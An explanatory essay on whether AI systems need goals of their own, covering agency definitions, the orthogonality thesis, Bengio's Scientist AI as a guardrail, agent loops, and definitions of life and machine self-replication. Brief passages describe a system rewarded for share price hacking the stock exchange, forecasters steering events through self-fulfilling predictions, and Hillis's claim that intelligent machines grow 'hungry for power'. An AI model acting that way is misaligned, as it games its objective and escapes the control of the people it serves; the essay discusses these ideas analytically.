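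Hardly anyone chooses all their final goals. We don't decide to like warmth or company, for example. If "goals of its own" meant goals with no outside source, people would not have any. A more useful test is whether a system would keep pursuing a goal after the people in charge withdrew it. An employee who stops working on a project when it is cancelled was pursuing the company's goal, while one who secretly continues at weekends has made it their own.

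Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, describes AI as agency without intelligence, the reverse of the usual claim that it is intelligence without agency. Barandiaran and Almendros explain that Floridi counts a system as an agent if it can do something without outside control, as a robot vacuum cleaner can. They think this standard is too broad, because not every output of a system is an action. For example, reaching for a bicycle is an action, but being blown into it by the wind is not.

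Floridi's denial that language models are intelligent also depends partly on how he defines intelligence. In his view, they succeed without the understanding that a person would need for the same task. The working definition here doesn't require such understanding, and under that definition the results on new games and research mathematics make his denial much harder to defend than it was in 2023, when he made it. His position is stronger for simpler machines such as the vacuum cleaner, which pursues a clean carpet but isn't intelligent by any common definition.

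### Intelligence as a map

The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins sees intelligence as a learned model of the world and argues that it needs no goals. In *Jeff Hawkins*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he compared such a model to an architect's model of a house, which people can use to work out the view from the swimming pool or the distance from the pool to the garage. Hawkins could also predict how the cap of an unfamiliar water bottle would turn and what noise the plastic would make, because he had a model of bottles in his head. A model like this can be used for many purposes but has no goals of its own.

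Hawkins compares the human neocortex to a map and thinks our drives come from elsewhere. He mentioned a hummingbird in his garden that cares for its young, which suggests that caring doesn't require high intelligence. A machine equivalent to the neocortex would understand the world without caring whether it continued to exist. A very smart car, for example, would not develop a wish to do something other than drive.

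He accepts that intelligent machines can have goals. He told Fridman that the equivalent of a neocortex is inert until someone puts it inside a system with a body (physical or virtual), goals and safeguards. He claims that designers have to supply these things because intelligence doesn't produce them.

Hawkins also holds that people learn mostly through movement, which makes the comparison with a map less convincing. We learn the layout of a new house by walking from room to room and opening the doors. Paper maps exist because surveyors decided where to walk, and a system that learns about the world for itself would also need some way of deciding where to look next. That is a kind of goal, even if it is only to make better predictions. A language model mostly avoids having to make this decision in its first stage of training, because it learns from what other people found out. The argument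 therefore works well for a finished model, or for one that learns from data somebody else has collected, but less well for a system that explores for itself.

The orthogonality thesis is a different claim, though people often mention it in this discussion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which states that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. An excellent chemist can use mostly the same knowledge to make medicines or poisons. A chess program that searches for winning moves would search just as well for losing ones if its programmers reversed the sign of its scores. Bostrom needed the word "almost" because a very simple system can't have a goal it can't represent, and an intelligent system whose goal was to be stupid would soon make itself less intelligent.

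Some philosophers reject the thesis because they think a sufficiently intelligent being would recognise what is good and therefore want it. Bostrom's defenders reply that an agent could recognise a moral truth without acting on it, and could pursue a goal it knows people call wicked. Either way, the thesis is about which goals an intelligent agent might have. It doesn't show that a system can be intelligent without any goals, or predict which goals a particular kind of training will produce.

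### A measure that requires actions

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter took the opposite approach to Hawkins and built goals into the definition. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they collected dozens of earlier definitions and concluded that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

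The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, a rule that gives its next action, or a probability for each possible action, after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward can never exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
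- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, as in Solomonoff's predictor.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with K = 3 and weight 1/8, and a more complex one with K = 5 and weight 1/32. An agent that expects a reward of 0.8 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complex one scores 0.8/8 + 0.2/32 = 0.106. An agent that expects 0.4 and 1.0 scores 0.4/8 + 1.0/32 = 0.081. The second agent ranks lower despite earning the full reward in the complex environment, because the simple one has more weight. With the full set of environments, nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program for every environment. The ranking can also change with the programming language used to measure program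 length.

The formula applies only to agents. Hawkins's map has no score, because it never acts. We could score a language model by treating its answers as actions and rewarding the correct ones, but then we would be supplying the goal. The score doesn't depend on whether π is trying to get the reward, so even a program that always outputs the same action gets one, though it is low. Like Schmidhuber's, this definition makes intelligence a property of agents, so it can't help us find out whether a machine without goals could solve the same problems.

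### A scientist with no stake in the answer

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to build a highly capable system that has no goals. He and his colleagues called it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Its two main parts are a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories that could explain the available data and gives each one a probability, which is higher for simpler theories and those that fit the data better. The inference machine answers questions by combining the theories' predictions.

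For example, an engineer might ask whether a bridge will survive a certain wind. Suppose a theory with a probability of 0.7 gives the bridge a 90% chance, and a rival theory with a probability of 0.3 gives it 20%. The overall chance of survival is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, or 69%. A system that used only the more likely theory would estimate 90% and be far too confident.

Scientist AI would also treat what people write as something to explain. If a contractor has written that a bridge is safe, an ordinary language model may learn to write similar claims. Scientist AI should conclude only that the contractor wrote it, and consider as possible reasons both that the bridge is safe and that the contractor wanted to be paid. The system would output only probabilities, and its training would not reward it for the effects of its answers. Bengio and his colleagues suggest that scientists could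 use it for research and that it could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and block it if that probability was too high.

However, predictions can affect what they predict. A widely trusted forecast that a bank will collapse may cause the collapse. If developers rewarded a system whenever its published forecasts came true, it could learn to prefer self-fulfilling forecasts, and would then be steering events after all. Training it only on events that its answers could not have influenced would remove this incentive. Controlling how people use the system would be harder. Someone could ask which of a thousand possible actions is most likely to make them rich, carry it out, report the result and ask again. The person and the machine together would be an agent, even though the machine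 only answered questions.

### How a predictor becomes an agent

A short program can take over the person's part in that arrangement. Suppose someone asks for a ticket on the earliest train that reaches Edinburgh before noon. A language-model agent might deal with the request like this:

1. A controlling program gives the model a text that contains the request, a list of tools and instructions for using each one.
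2. The model predicts the next tokens as usual. In this context, the likely continuation is a request to search the timetable.
3. The controlling program recognises the request and runs the search. The model has still produced nothing but text.
4. The program adds the search results to the text, and the model continues from there, perhaps with a request to buy a ticket for the 7:30.
5. The cycle repeats until the model writes that the task is finished or the program reaches a limit on time or cost.

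This system's goal is a sentence in its input. If we replace "Edinburgh" with "Cardiff", the same model will pursue a different goal. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the arrangement to the film *Memento*, whose hero can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to keep track of what he is trying to do. They also describe how developers strengthen such systems, for example by storing summaries of earlier work, asking the model to write a plan first, or having several agents check one another's results.

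The loop gives the model a way to act, but a model that has only learned to imitate text may use it badly. Reinforcement learning helps by rewarding whole attempts. Suppose the agent checks the timetable first in half its attempts and relies on what it remembers from training in the other half. It gets the right ticket 90% of the time when it checks and 40% of the time when it relies on memory, so the average is 65%. If the right ticket earns a reward of 1 and any other result earns 0, attempts that begin with checking have a mean reward of 0.9, which is 0.25 above the overall average.

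A standard training rule multiplies that 0.25 by one minus the probability of the choice, which here is 0.5. With a step size of 1, it adds the result, 0.125, to the model's score for checking and subtracts it from the score for using memory. The scores now differ by 0.25, so the formula from the spam filter gives a probability of checking of 1/(1 + e^−0.25), or 56%. Attempts that begin with memory do 0.25 worse than average, so they also raise the score for checking and lower the score for memory by the same amount. After many attempts, the agent nearly always checks first.

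The agent gets no reward for the search itself. Checking becomes more likely because of what happens several steps later, and Butlin thinks this feature makes a system an agent. Imitation, by contrast, improves each output separately. The argument for agency also applies to reasoning models without tools, because the early steps of a solution become more likely when they lead to a correct answer.

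A system trained with reward doesn't necessarily want reward. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving children, but people evolved to want things like sugar and company. Training similarly strengthens whatever tendencies led to reward, which might be a desire to please the user, a habit of checking timetables or something nobody has thought of.

Reward may not be able to express every goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the belief that it can among the field's dogmas. Earlier work by Abel and others gives an example. Suppose we want a robot to keep going round a circular track in one direction, and we don't mind which. If the reward depends only on the robot's position and its next move, no reward can make "always clockwise" and "always anticlockwise" equally good and better than everything else, because switching direction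 at every step would earn just as much. A reward that also depended on the previous move would solve this, but the designer has to notice the problem first.

### Why useful machines tend to get goals

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts much of Hawkins's picture of the brain and agrees that a map has no motives. But Hawkins wants intelligent machines to build a settlement on Mars, and they won't do that unless someone gives them goals. Byrnes thinks this is far harder than Hawkins assumes.

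He imagines a machine with two parts, one that understands the world and proposes plans, and a judge that approves or rejects them. The judge can't be another intelligent system with aims, because we would then have to explain where those aims came from. But a simple judge has no built-in concept of a lubricant. To approve a plan for finding one, it has to learn that lubricant is valuable because a gear needs it, the gear because an oxygen machine needs it, and the oxygen machine because the settlement needs it. Byrnes thinks the brain passes value back from ends to means in roughly this way. But somebody still has to write the rule that makes the settlement valuable, and a simple rule is likely to leave out much of what its writer intended. For example, "a higher share price is better" would rate hacking the stock exchange as highly as good management if both raised the price equally.

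Developers of language models partly solve this problem by training the judge as well. When they use people's ratings to train a model, as Barandiaran and Almendros describe, they often train a separate network to predict the ratings and use it for most of the judging. The predicted ratings reflect much that nobody could write down as a rule. But they reflect what people approve of, which differs from what is good for them whenever they can't tell a right answer from a persuasive wrong one.

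Byrnes also doubts that a system could think well about hard problems without any reward. The answer to an easy question may simply come to mind, but for a hard one we try a special case, break the problem into parts or abandon an approach that isn't working. Byrnes thinks we learn these strategies because they lead to reward. Learning to predict can't select them in the same way, because "I will now try a special case" and "I will now give up" both come true whenever the system acts on them, so training for accuracy wouldn't favor either one.

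Reasoning models are good evidence for this, since developers trained them to solve hard problems by rewarding correct answers. But a system can also learn the strategies by imitating another model. Barandiaran and Almendros report that DeepSeek used a large reasoning model to generate about 800,000 examples, then trained smaller models to imitate them. The smaller models learned to reason without being rewarded for it, although the model they copied had been trained with rewards. Reward therefore seems more important for discovering how to reason than for the reasoning itself.

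The goals can also be very limited. A system that has learned to search hard for a proof needs to prefer steps that lead towards one. It doesn't need to care whether anyone publishes the proof, or whether it will be switched off afterwards. So even if Byrnes is right that hard thinking requires goals, they might last only while the system is working on the problem.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that the systems people build won't stay limited to giving advice. A system that only advises has to wait for a person to act. If a task has 200 steps and a person needs five minutes to approve each, the approvals alone take nearly 17 hours, and a competitor who lets the system act will finish first. Gwern also thought agents would become more intelligent than tools. Choosing which data to learn from, which experiment to run and how long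 to think about a problem are all actions, and a system that learns to choose them well will learn more from the same effort. A medical program that can order a blood test, for example, will often make a better diagnosis than one that has only the existing notes.

The industry has largely gone the way Gwern expected, and companies now sell agents that write software and use websites. His argument about incentives is a good reason to expect agents, but it doesn't show that a capable tool is impossible to build. Incentives can also change. A hospital may insist that a doctor approve every prescription, however long it takes, and a law could require its competitors to do the same. Scientist AI would also be worth more if customers had to show that their systems were safe.

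The computer scientist Daniel Hillis (2015) went further in *I Think, Therefore AI*, predicting that thinking machines will be ambitious and "hungry for power", both physical and computational, because it is in the nature of intelligence to grow. As evidence, he compared them to corporations and governments, which were designed to serve people but developed goals that never quite match their designers' intentions.

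One of many examples is the American charity now called the March of Dimes, which began in 1938 as a campaign against polio. After vaccines had largely brought polio under control, it took up birth defects. But the people in the charity had jobs and a cause they believed in, so its survival is hard to attribute to intelligence itself. Organisations also compete, and we mostly see the ones that lasted. The comparison is better evidence for Hillis's more modest point, that designers don't get exactly the goals they intended. To show that intelligence alone produces ambition, he would need something like the argument for instrumental convergence, which starts from an agent that already has a goal.

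### Measuring goals in language models

Some researchers have tried to measure how strongly language models pursue goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (Matt MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses something close to Dennett's strategy. It measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that the system is trying to maximise some quantity. If the assumption doesn't help, the system scores zero for that goal. A mouse that takes the shortest route to the cheese from every starting point gets a high score for the goal of reaching the cheese, and one that wanders at random does not. Researchers have to choose which goals to test, so a system could score zero for all of them and still have another goal.

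In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to separate motivation from ability, since a model that fails at a task might lack the skill or might have it and not use it. They gave models tasks such as building towers from blocks, which required gathering information, thinking carefully and carrying out a plan. They also tested each skill separately and used the results to estimate how well each model could have done the whole task. For example, a model is not making full use of its ability if it measures blocks carefully when that is its only task, but takes one hasty measurement when it also has to build a tower.

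Most of the Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic models tested fell short of what their skills would have allowed. The shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, and encouraging the models in the prompt made only a moderate difference. This suggests that ability and the tendency to use it are partly separate. But the researchers set the goals, so the experiment measured how well models pursue goals they are given and couldn't show whether they have goals of their own.

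In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for preferences in models by asking them to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk should also prefer tea to milk, and if a set of choices has few contradictions, it can be summarised by giving each outcome a value. Larger models' choices were more consistent. This is some evidence that models acquire preferences nobody deliberately gave them, and that these preferences become more consistent as models improve. However, the models had to pick one outcome from each pair, and consistent answers don't show that a model would act on them. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan and colleagues found that trivial changes in how a survey is presented can change the values a model appears to have.

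In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues looked at models' mistakes instead. A model that pursued the wrong goal should keep making the same kind of mistake when it repeats a task, while an erratic model's mistakes should vary. The researchers found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more erratic their failures looked. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones in some experiments and less consistent in others, so greater capability did not reliably come with greater consistency on these tasks. However, developers who want agents to work for days at a time have good reason to train them to be consistent.

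## Does intelligence depend on being alive?

The biologist Johannes Jaeger thinks that only organisms are agents and that general intelligence requires agency. If he is right about both, a machine would have to be alive to be generally intelligent. Others think that life and intelligence have little to do with each other, and still others think that they are the same thing. Comparing these views requires a definition of life, and researchers use several.

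### Five kinds of definition

Hintze counts five families of definitions of life. The oldest is thermodynamic and comes from a 1944 book by the physicist Erwin Schrödinger. It defines a living thing as something that keeps itself orderly by consuming free energy, which is energy that can do work. A bacterium, for example, uses the energy in sugar to repair damage that would otherwise make it fall apart. The definition is very broad, because a candle flame also keeps its shape by consuming wax.

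The chemoton, which the Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti proposed in 1971, is a minimal living system with three parts: a metabolism, a membrane and a molecule that stores information. The metabolism makes material for the other two, and copying the molecule releases a substance that the membrane needs to grow. The parts therefore grow in step until the system splits in two.

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term "autopoiesis" in 1972 for a system that continuously produces its own parts and boundary. In a cell, metabolism makes proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only if the cell's interior has the right chemistry. The membrane maintains that chemistry by controlling what enters and leaves, and the cell builds the membrane from those fats and proteins. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (2026) contrasts this with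 a car factory, which produces cars, not more factories.

Darwinian definitions focus on populations. NASA uses one of these, "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution".

The last family treats life as a cluster of properties. Koh and Ling (2023), in *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life*, use a strict version, a checklist based on seven properties that the biochemist Daniel Koshland proposed. A living thing needs a program (in a bacterium, its genes), a way to change the program, a boundary, a supply of energy, the ability to repair or reproduce itself, the ability to adapt, and a way to keep its chemical reactions from interfering with each other. Koh and Ling add that an incomplete system is also alive if it contains a program and can repurpose a living system, as a virus does.

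The table applies the five definitions to four cases.

| Definition | Bacterium | Mule | Virus | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic | Yes | Yes | Not between infections | Doubtful |
| Chemoton | Yes | Its cells qualify | No | No |
| Autopoietic | Yes | Yes | No | No, though Hintze thinks it comes close |
| Darwinian | Yes | Only as a member of a wider population | Yes, if it may rely on a host | Not if it only copies its own file |
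| Cluster (Koh and Ling) | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the added clause | Probably not |

A mule digests hay, heals its wounds and replaces its cells, so it passes every test for life that concerns a single body. As an individual, it fails only the Darwinian test, because it can't breed. A virus is almost the reverse. It consumes no energy and makes nothing between infections, but viruses do evolve, and flu viruses evolve so fast that we need a new vaccine every year.

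Hintze points out that training a language model uses electrical energy to create order in the model. But a trained model can sit on a switched-off disk for years without changing, while a bacterium must keep using energy to stay organised. Hintze also thinks models come close to autopoiesis, because they write code and training data that go into making language models. However, writing these doesn't change the model's own weights, and the model had no part in producing the chips it runs on.

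Software has a better chance of meeting the Darwinian definition if we drop the word "chemical". A model that copies its own file exactly produces no variation for selection to act on, but Hintze's experiments suggest that very small models can reproduce in other ways that allow evolution.

Koh and Ling concluded that computer viruses are alive and that a text file on a server is not. The file can't copy or change itself. They didn't assess language models, but a model's stored numbers resemble the text file in both respects.

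*Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* points out a general weakness of checklists like this. Life on Earth is our only sample, so a property that every known organism shares might be an accident of our planet's history.

None of the first four definitions mentions intelligence, and the closest item on Koshland's list is the ability to adapt. Adopting any of these therefore makes life and intelligence separate by definition, but doesn't show whether they are separate in fact.

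### Comparing experts' definitions

Some experts include something like intelligence in their definition of life. In *What Lives?*, Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2025) asked researchers from biology, physics, computer science and engineering to define life in at most three sentences, and analysed 68 answers. They sorted the answers by hand and found that 12 involved cognition or intelligence and 17 involved autonomy, agency or goals, compared with 14 that involved reproduction, evolution or heredity.

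They then had three language models rate how well each pair of definitions agreed, from −1 for incompatible to 1 for fully aligned, and averaged 18 ratings for each pair. A program started with every definition in its own group and repeatedly merged the most similar groups. It stopped when another merger would have joined clearly different ideas, which left eight groups.

The two largest groups contained 45 of the 68 definitions. One described life as a self-maintaining system that processes information and pursues goals, and the other emphasised using energy and maintaining boundaries. According to a group of only two definitions, there is no objective line between living and non-living things.

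The groups are not very stable. Using each model's ratings separately gave between 7 and 11 groups, and the three groupings matched on whether two definitions belonged together for only 54% of pairs. One group had four members in the 2025 preprint but five when Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2026) published the study in a journal. The researchers chose the experts themselves, and two of the definitions came from members of the research team, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Michael Levin. They don't claim that the sample is representative.

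Bender and colleagues conclude that we should stop treating life as a yes-or-no matter, because definitions of life vary continuously. But these definitions are opinions, and opinions can vary continuously even when the thing they describe does not. Witnesses' estimates of a burglar's height, for example, form a continuous range even though the burglar has only one height. Life may well be a matter of degree, but we would have to learn that by studying viruses and cells.

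### Is metabolism necessary?

In *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1999), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden asked the narrower question of whether a creature that exists only inside a computer could be alive. She distinguished three meanings of "metabolism". In the weakest, it means depending on energy, which every running program does. In the second, a system stores and budgets its own energy, like a robot that returns to its charger before the battery runs out. In the third, a system uses its energy to build and maintain its own body as well as to act.

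Boden thought life requires the third kind. A simulated creature may have a number labelled "energy" that falls whenever the creature moves, but it doesn't use that number to build a body. She concluded that purely virtual life is impossible, although people might make living things out of new materials.

One objection to Boden's requirement is that it generalises from life on Earth. But anyone who drops it needs another way to distinguish a program that is alive from one that simulates life well. The Darwinian definition provides one, since programs that copy themselves with errors actually evolve, whether or not they have bodies.

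On Boden's view, a language model isn't alive, however well it writes. This would rule out intelligence only if intelligence requires life.

### Intelligence as a means of staying alive

De Collibus (2023) argues in *Are Large Language Models "alive"?* that intelligence does not depend on being alive. He gives the example of a tick, which is fully alive but has very little intelligence. It is blind and deaf, and responds only to the smell of a mammal's skin, the warmth of the mammal's body and the sense of having landed on it. It can wait on a branch for up to 18 years until a mammal passes.

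Organisms were alive long before any of them were intelligent, so De Collibus treats intelligence as a tool for staying alive. Nobody has shown that intelligence can give rise to life. He adds that we simulate life far less well than we simulate intelligence. Researchers were still struggling to model a nematode, a tiny worm, when language models could already hold a conversation.

This is a good reply to people who think a chatbot must be alive because it talks like a person. It is less helpful on whether intelligence requires life, because both sides agree that life came first. For most of history people made light by burning things, but that didn't establish that lamps need a flame, and the electric lamp showed that they don't. A capable machine that wasn't alive would similarly show that intelligence doesn't require life. Language models are a good candidate, given their results on unfamiliar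 games and research mathematics.

However, the comparison fits poorly with De Collibus's own definition of intelligence as complex adaptation to an environment. That definition suits spiders, but a language model has no environment in which it has to survive. His argument is stronger under the working definition, which requires only that a system can solve problems.

### From self-manufacture to general intelligence

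Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, would not accept a language model as a counterexample. He argues in four steps:

1. Organisms are autopoietic. They have to keep making themselves, or they fall apart.
2. They therefore have a goal that nobody gave them, which is to go on existing. A program has no such goal, because people can store it, delete it and reload it without any effort on its part.
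3. A system that acts on goals of its own is an agent. A program's goals always come from people, so it is only a tool.
4. General intelligence includes setting one's own goals, so it requires agency.

Jaeger predicts that current methods are extremely unlikely to produce true general intelligence, however large the models become. If anyone ever creates it, he expects it to come from a biological laboratory.

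He allows that a program could imitate autopoiesis, but he thinks the imitation would always be incomplete. This idea comes from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Rajan et al., 2026) describes autopoiesis as the biological form of what Rosen called closure to efficient causation, which roughly means that an organism itself makes whatever does the making inside it. A simulated cell, by contrast, depends on a computer that it didn't build. That may be a good reason to deny that the simulated cell is alive, but we can't infer from it which problems the computer can solve.

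Someone with a strict account of agency can accept the first three steps and still reject the fourth. Jaeger defines general intelligence as seven abilities: reasoning, solving problems, learning, using common sense, setting and adjusting goals, dealing with ambiguity, and creating new representations of what one knows. By this definition, any system that can't set goals lacks general intelligence.

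The working definition of intelligence applies regardless of who sets the problem. Someone who could solve any problem we gave them but never chose one would be odd but still intelligent. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a group of authors who think current language models already have general intelligence, and who respond to the objection that models lack agency. They point out that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

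Jaeger also makes a testable claim about abilities. He says that organisms live in a "large world", where most problems are vague and an organism has to work out what matters, while algorithms live in a "small world", where people have specified everything in advance. He argues that no algorithm can work out what is relevant by searching, because it would first have to decide what to search through, which raises the same problem again. In his view, organisms escape this regress because their needs make some things matter to them, as sugar matters to a hungry bacterium, whereas nothing matters to a program. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that agency and cognition are not computational.

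But a bacterium avoids the regress without thinking, because evolution favoured ancestors that responded to sugar. It inherits that response, so it doesn't have to consider everything else. Training could likewise lead a neural network to pick out what is relevant, even though the network doesn't need food.

Experiments partly support Jaeger, who argues that general intelligence depends on how a system is organised and not on its size. Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant clauses to school mathematics problems. The clauses misled language models, but they misled the strongest far less than the weakest, even though none of the models was more alive than the others.

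The games in ARC-AGI-3 are a harder test because the player has to work out what matters in them. With its memory features on, GPT-6 Astra did this about as efficiently as people do and kept notes in its own shorthand. This looks like dealing with an ill-defined situation and creating new representations, two of the abilities Jaeger said algorithms can't have.

He could fairly reply that a game with fixed rules is still a small world. He could also say the model is only imitating these abilities, but if imitating an ability and having it lead to the same results in every test, no test could count against his prediction. Researchers still disagree about whether any machine has general intelligence, so the prediction hasn't clearly failed. But it looks much less likely to be right than it did in 2023, because the progress has come from ordinary computers, not biological laboratories.

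### Is there mind wherever there is life?

Jaeger draws on the philosopher Evan Thompson, who argued in *Mind in Life* (2007) that the organisation of the mind is an enriched version of the organisation of life. Sugar is food only if there is an organism, such as a bacterium, that can live on it. By keeping itself alive, the bacterium makes things around it good or bad for it, and Thompson regards this as a very simple form of mind. On his view, single cells already had the beginnings of mind, so it did not appear suddenly in animals with large brains.

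If Thompson is right, being alive is enough for a minimal mind, but it doesn't follow that a system must be alive to solve problems. His account is more relevant to whether anything has meaning for a machine. A language model can explain how bacteria digest sugar, but nothing is food or poison to the model itself, so one might say that the explanation has meaning only for the people who read it. Even so, the explanation could be correct and a doctor could use it.

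Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, are more interested in what engineers can learn from organisms. They define intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means, a definition attributed to the psychologist William James, and they find examples of it well outside the brain. Eight to ten cells usually form the wall of a newt's kidney tubule. When researchers produced newts with larger cells, fewer cells formed the same tube, and when the cells were enormous, a single cell bent round to form it. In another experiment, barium destroyed the heads of flatworms, which then grew new heads that could tolerate it.

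Pezzulo and Levin recommend building machines on similar principles. For example, the parts of a machine could solve problems of their own, as cells do, and the machine could continually rebuild its abilities. They also compare organisms by the size of the goals they can pursue. A bacterium tracks the sugar in its immediate surroundings, while a person can work towards stable food prices in the next century.

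Few machines could recover, as the newts and flatworms do, from such drastic changes to their own parts. This makes organisms a useful source of ideas, but it doesn't show that intelligence requires life. The principles may be more useful for robots that have to survive damage than for programs that prove theorems, which already do well without them. The paper discloses that Levin's laboratory receives research money from a company that hopes to work on AI inspired by biology.

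### Life and intelligence as one process

Agüera y Arcas sees life and intelligence as a single process, so he doesn't think either depends on the other. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), he treats the history of intelligence on Earth as the history of life. In his answer to Bender and colleagues, he defined life as a "self-modifying computational phase of matter" that arises through evolution. A cell follows instructions stored in its DNA and also copies them, much as a computer can run a program and copy it. An organism that predicts its surroundings better is more likely to survive, and Agüera y Arcas uses "intelligence" to mean prediction.

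He describes AI as the latest "major evolutionary transition", a term that the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry used for events such as the evolution of animals from single-celled organisms. In these transitions, things that could once reproduce alone join into a larger whole and can then reproduce only as part of it. They divide the work among themselves, and new ways of storing and passing on information appear.

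Agüera y Arcas thinks people and machines are joining in this way. To show how much we now depend on machines, he imagines a weapon that destroys a country's electronics with a pulse of radiation. Water pumps, farms and supply chains would stop, and a great many people would soon die, whereas the same pulse would have done little harm a century ago.

AI fits the second and third features better than the first. People can still have children without AI, and language models never reproduced independently before people started using them. Even if people and machines did form a living whole, the machines might not be alive, just as a snail's shell is part of a living snail but is not itself alive.

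If life and intelligence are one process, an oak tree must be intelligent to some degree, which Agüera y Arcas seems happy to accept. But "intelligence" then has a much broader meaning than usual. He calls language models both intelligent and alive in this sense, but we would still have to examine separately whether they can repair themselves, reproduce or evolve, just as we would if life and intelligence were unrelated.

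### Would a living machine matter morally?

A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake how we treat it. Being alive doesn't seem to be enough for moral status, or at least not for much of it. We kill huge numbers of bacteria whenever we brush our teeth, without feeling guilty. We object to someone kicking a dog mainly because the dog can feel it. The capacity to feel, which philosophers call sentience, is different from life, since a bacterium is alive but probably feels nothing. A machine that could feel pain would have moral status even if it met none of the five definitions of life.

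Some people think life matters morally even without feeling. The New Atlantis' *AI Will Seem to Be Alive* uses Aristotle's idea that living things can flourish or fail to flourish. We can tell a healthy horse from a sick one, but it makes no sense to ask how to help a deposit of iron ore thrive. The essay describes an imaginary colony of robots that travels to the asteroid belt, builds new colonies from what it finds there, and evolves over decades in ways its programmers never expected. Such a colony might be able to flourish without being conscious, and the essay leaves open what moral status it would have.

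If flourishing gives a being any claim on us, the claim must be weak, because bacteria flourish too and we take antibiotics without regret. The essay's most persuasive examples are cattle so heavy with muscle that they can't walk and chickens with no room to scratch for food. These animals can probably suffer, so it's hard to tell how much of our discomfort comes from their failure to flourish rather than from their suffering.

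Life could also matter indirectly, if only living things can feel. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Being You* (2021) that feeling and life are closely connected. The brain constantly predicts and regulates the body's state, including temperature and blood sugar, because the body will die if these move too far from normal. Seth thinks that emotions and moods come from these predictions, and that the need for regulation extends down to cells that keep themselves alive. He therefore links consciousness more closely to life than to intelligence, and doubts that language models will become conscious just by becoming more capable.

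Seth presents this as a plausible theory, not a proof. Others think the right computation would be enough for consciousness, whatever carries it out. They could say that regulating blood sugar matters only for the information processing involved, and that a computer could do the same processing for a simulated body. If they are right, a language model's lack of a metabolism has no bearing on whether it can suffer. If Seth is right, we have less reason to worry about current language models than about future machines that have to keep themselves alive. Following Pezzulo and Levin's advice would bring engineers closer to building such machines.

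## How can machines reproduce, and does it take intelligence?

Bacteria reproduce without thinking, so living things don't need intelligence to multiply. But a factory makes cars only because engineers understand cars, and a machine that built copies of itself might similarly need to understand its own design.

### A description used twice

The mathematician John von Neumann, in *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he wrote in 1948, began with a reason to doubt that machines could reproduce. A machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of the product, plus equipment to follow it. It would then have to be more complicated than what it builds, so each generation would be simpler than the last. Yet organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves, and evolution has often produced complicated organisms from simpler ones.

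To resolve this, von Neumann imagined a reservoir full of floating machine parts, of about a dozen kinds. The machine that reproduces there has three devices:

1. The builder takes a description of any machine, collects the parts and assembles it.
2. The copier duplicates any description, much as office equipment of the time could duplicate a punched tape.
3. The controller makes the builder assemble the machine in the description, makes the copier duplicate the description, puts the duplicate inside the new machine, and releases it.

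Suppose we give these devices a description of all three. The builder assembles a new builder, copier and controller. The copier duplicates the description, and the controller adds the duplicate to the new machine, which is then the same as the old one and can repeat the process. The description only has to cover the three devices because the copier duplicates it. Otherwise it would also have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever.

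A sentence can reproduce in the same way:

> Write out the following words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write out the following words, then write them again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instructions in this sentence writes the same sentence again. The words in quotation marks are the description. The reader writes them once without the marks, which produces the instructions for the next reader, and once with the marks, which copies the description. A human reader has to know English, but a computer can carry out the equivalent by fixed rules. Programs that output their own code are called quines, and *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) includes them among the replicators that people have made by hand.

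No step in von Neumann's scheme requires understanding. The builder follows one instruction after another, and the copier would duplicate nonsense just as accurately.

*Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explains that he knew this was not the simplest way for a machine to replicate. He wanted to know what a machine needs to evolve, and the separate description makes evolution possible. If someone miscopies "words" as "phrase" inside the quotation marks, the mistake appears in both halves of the next sentence and in every later one. The same mistake outside the marks disappears after one generation, because the next reader copies only what is inside them. Some mistakes eventually stop the copying. If "again" inside the marks became "never", the next sentence would still have both halves, but anyone who obeyed it would leave out the second.

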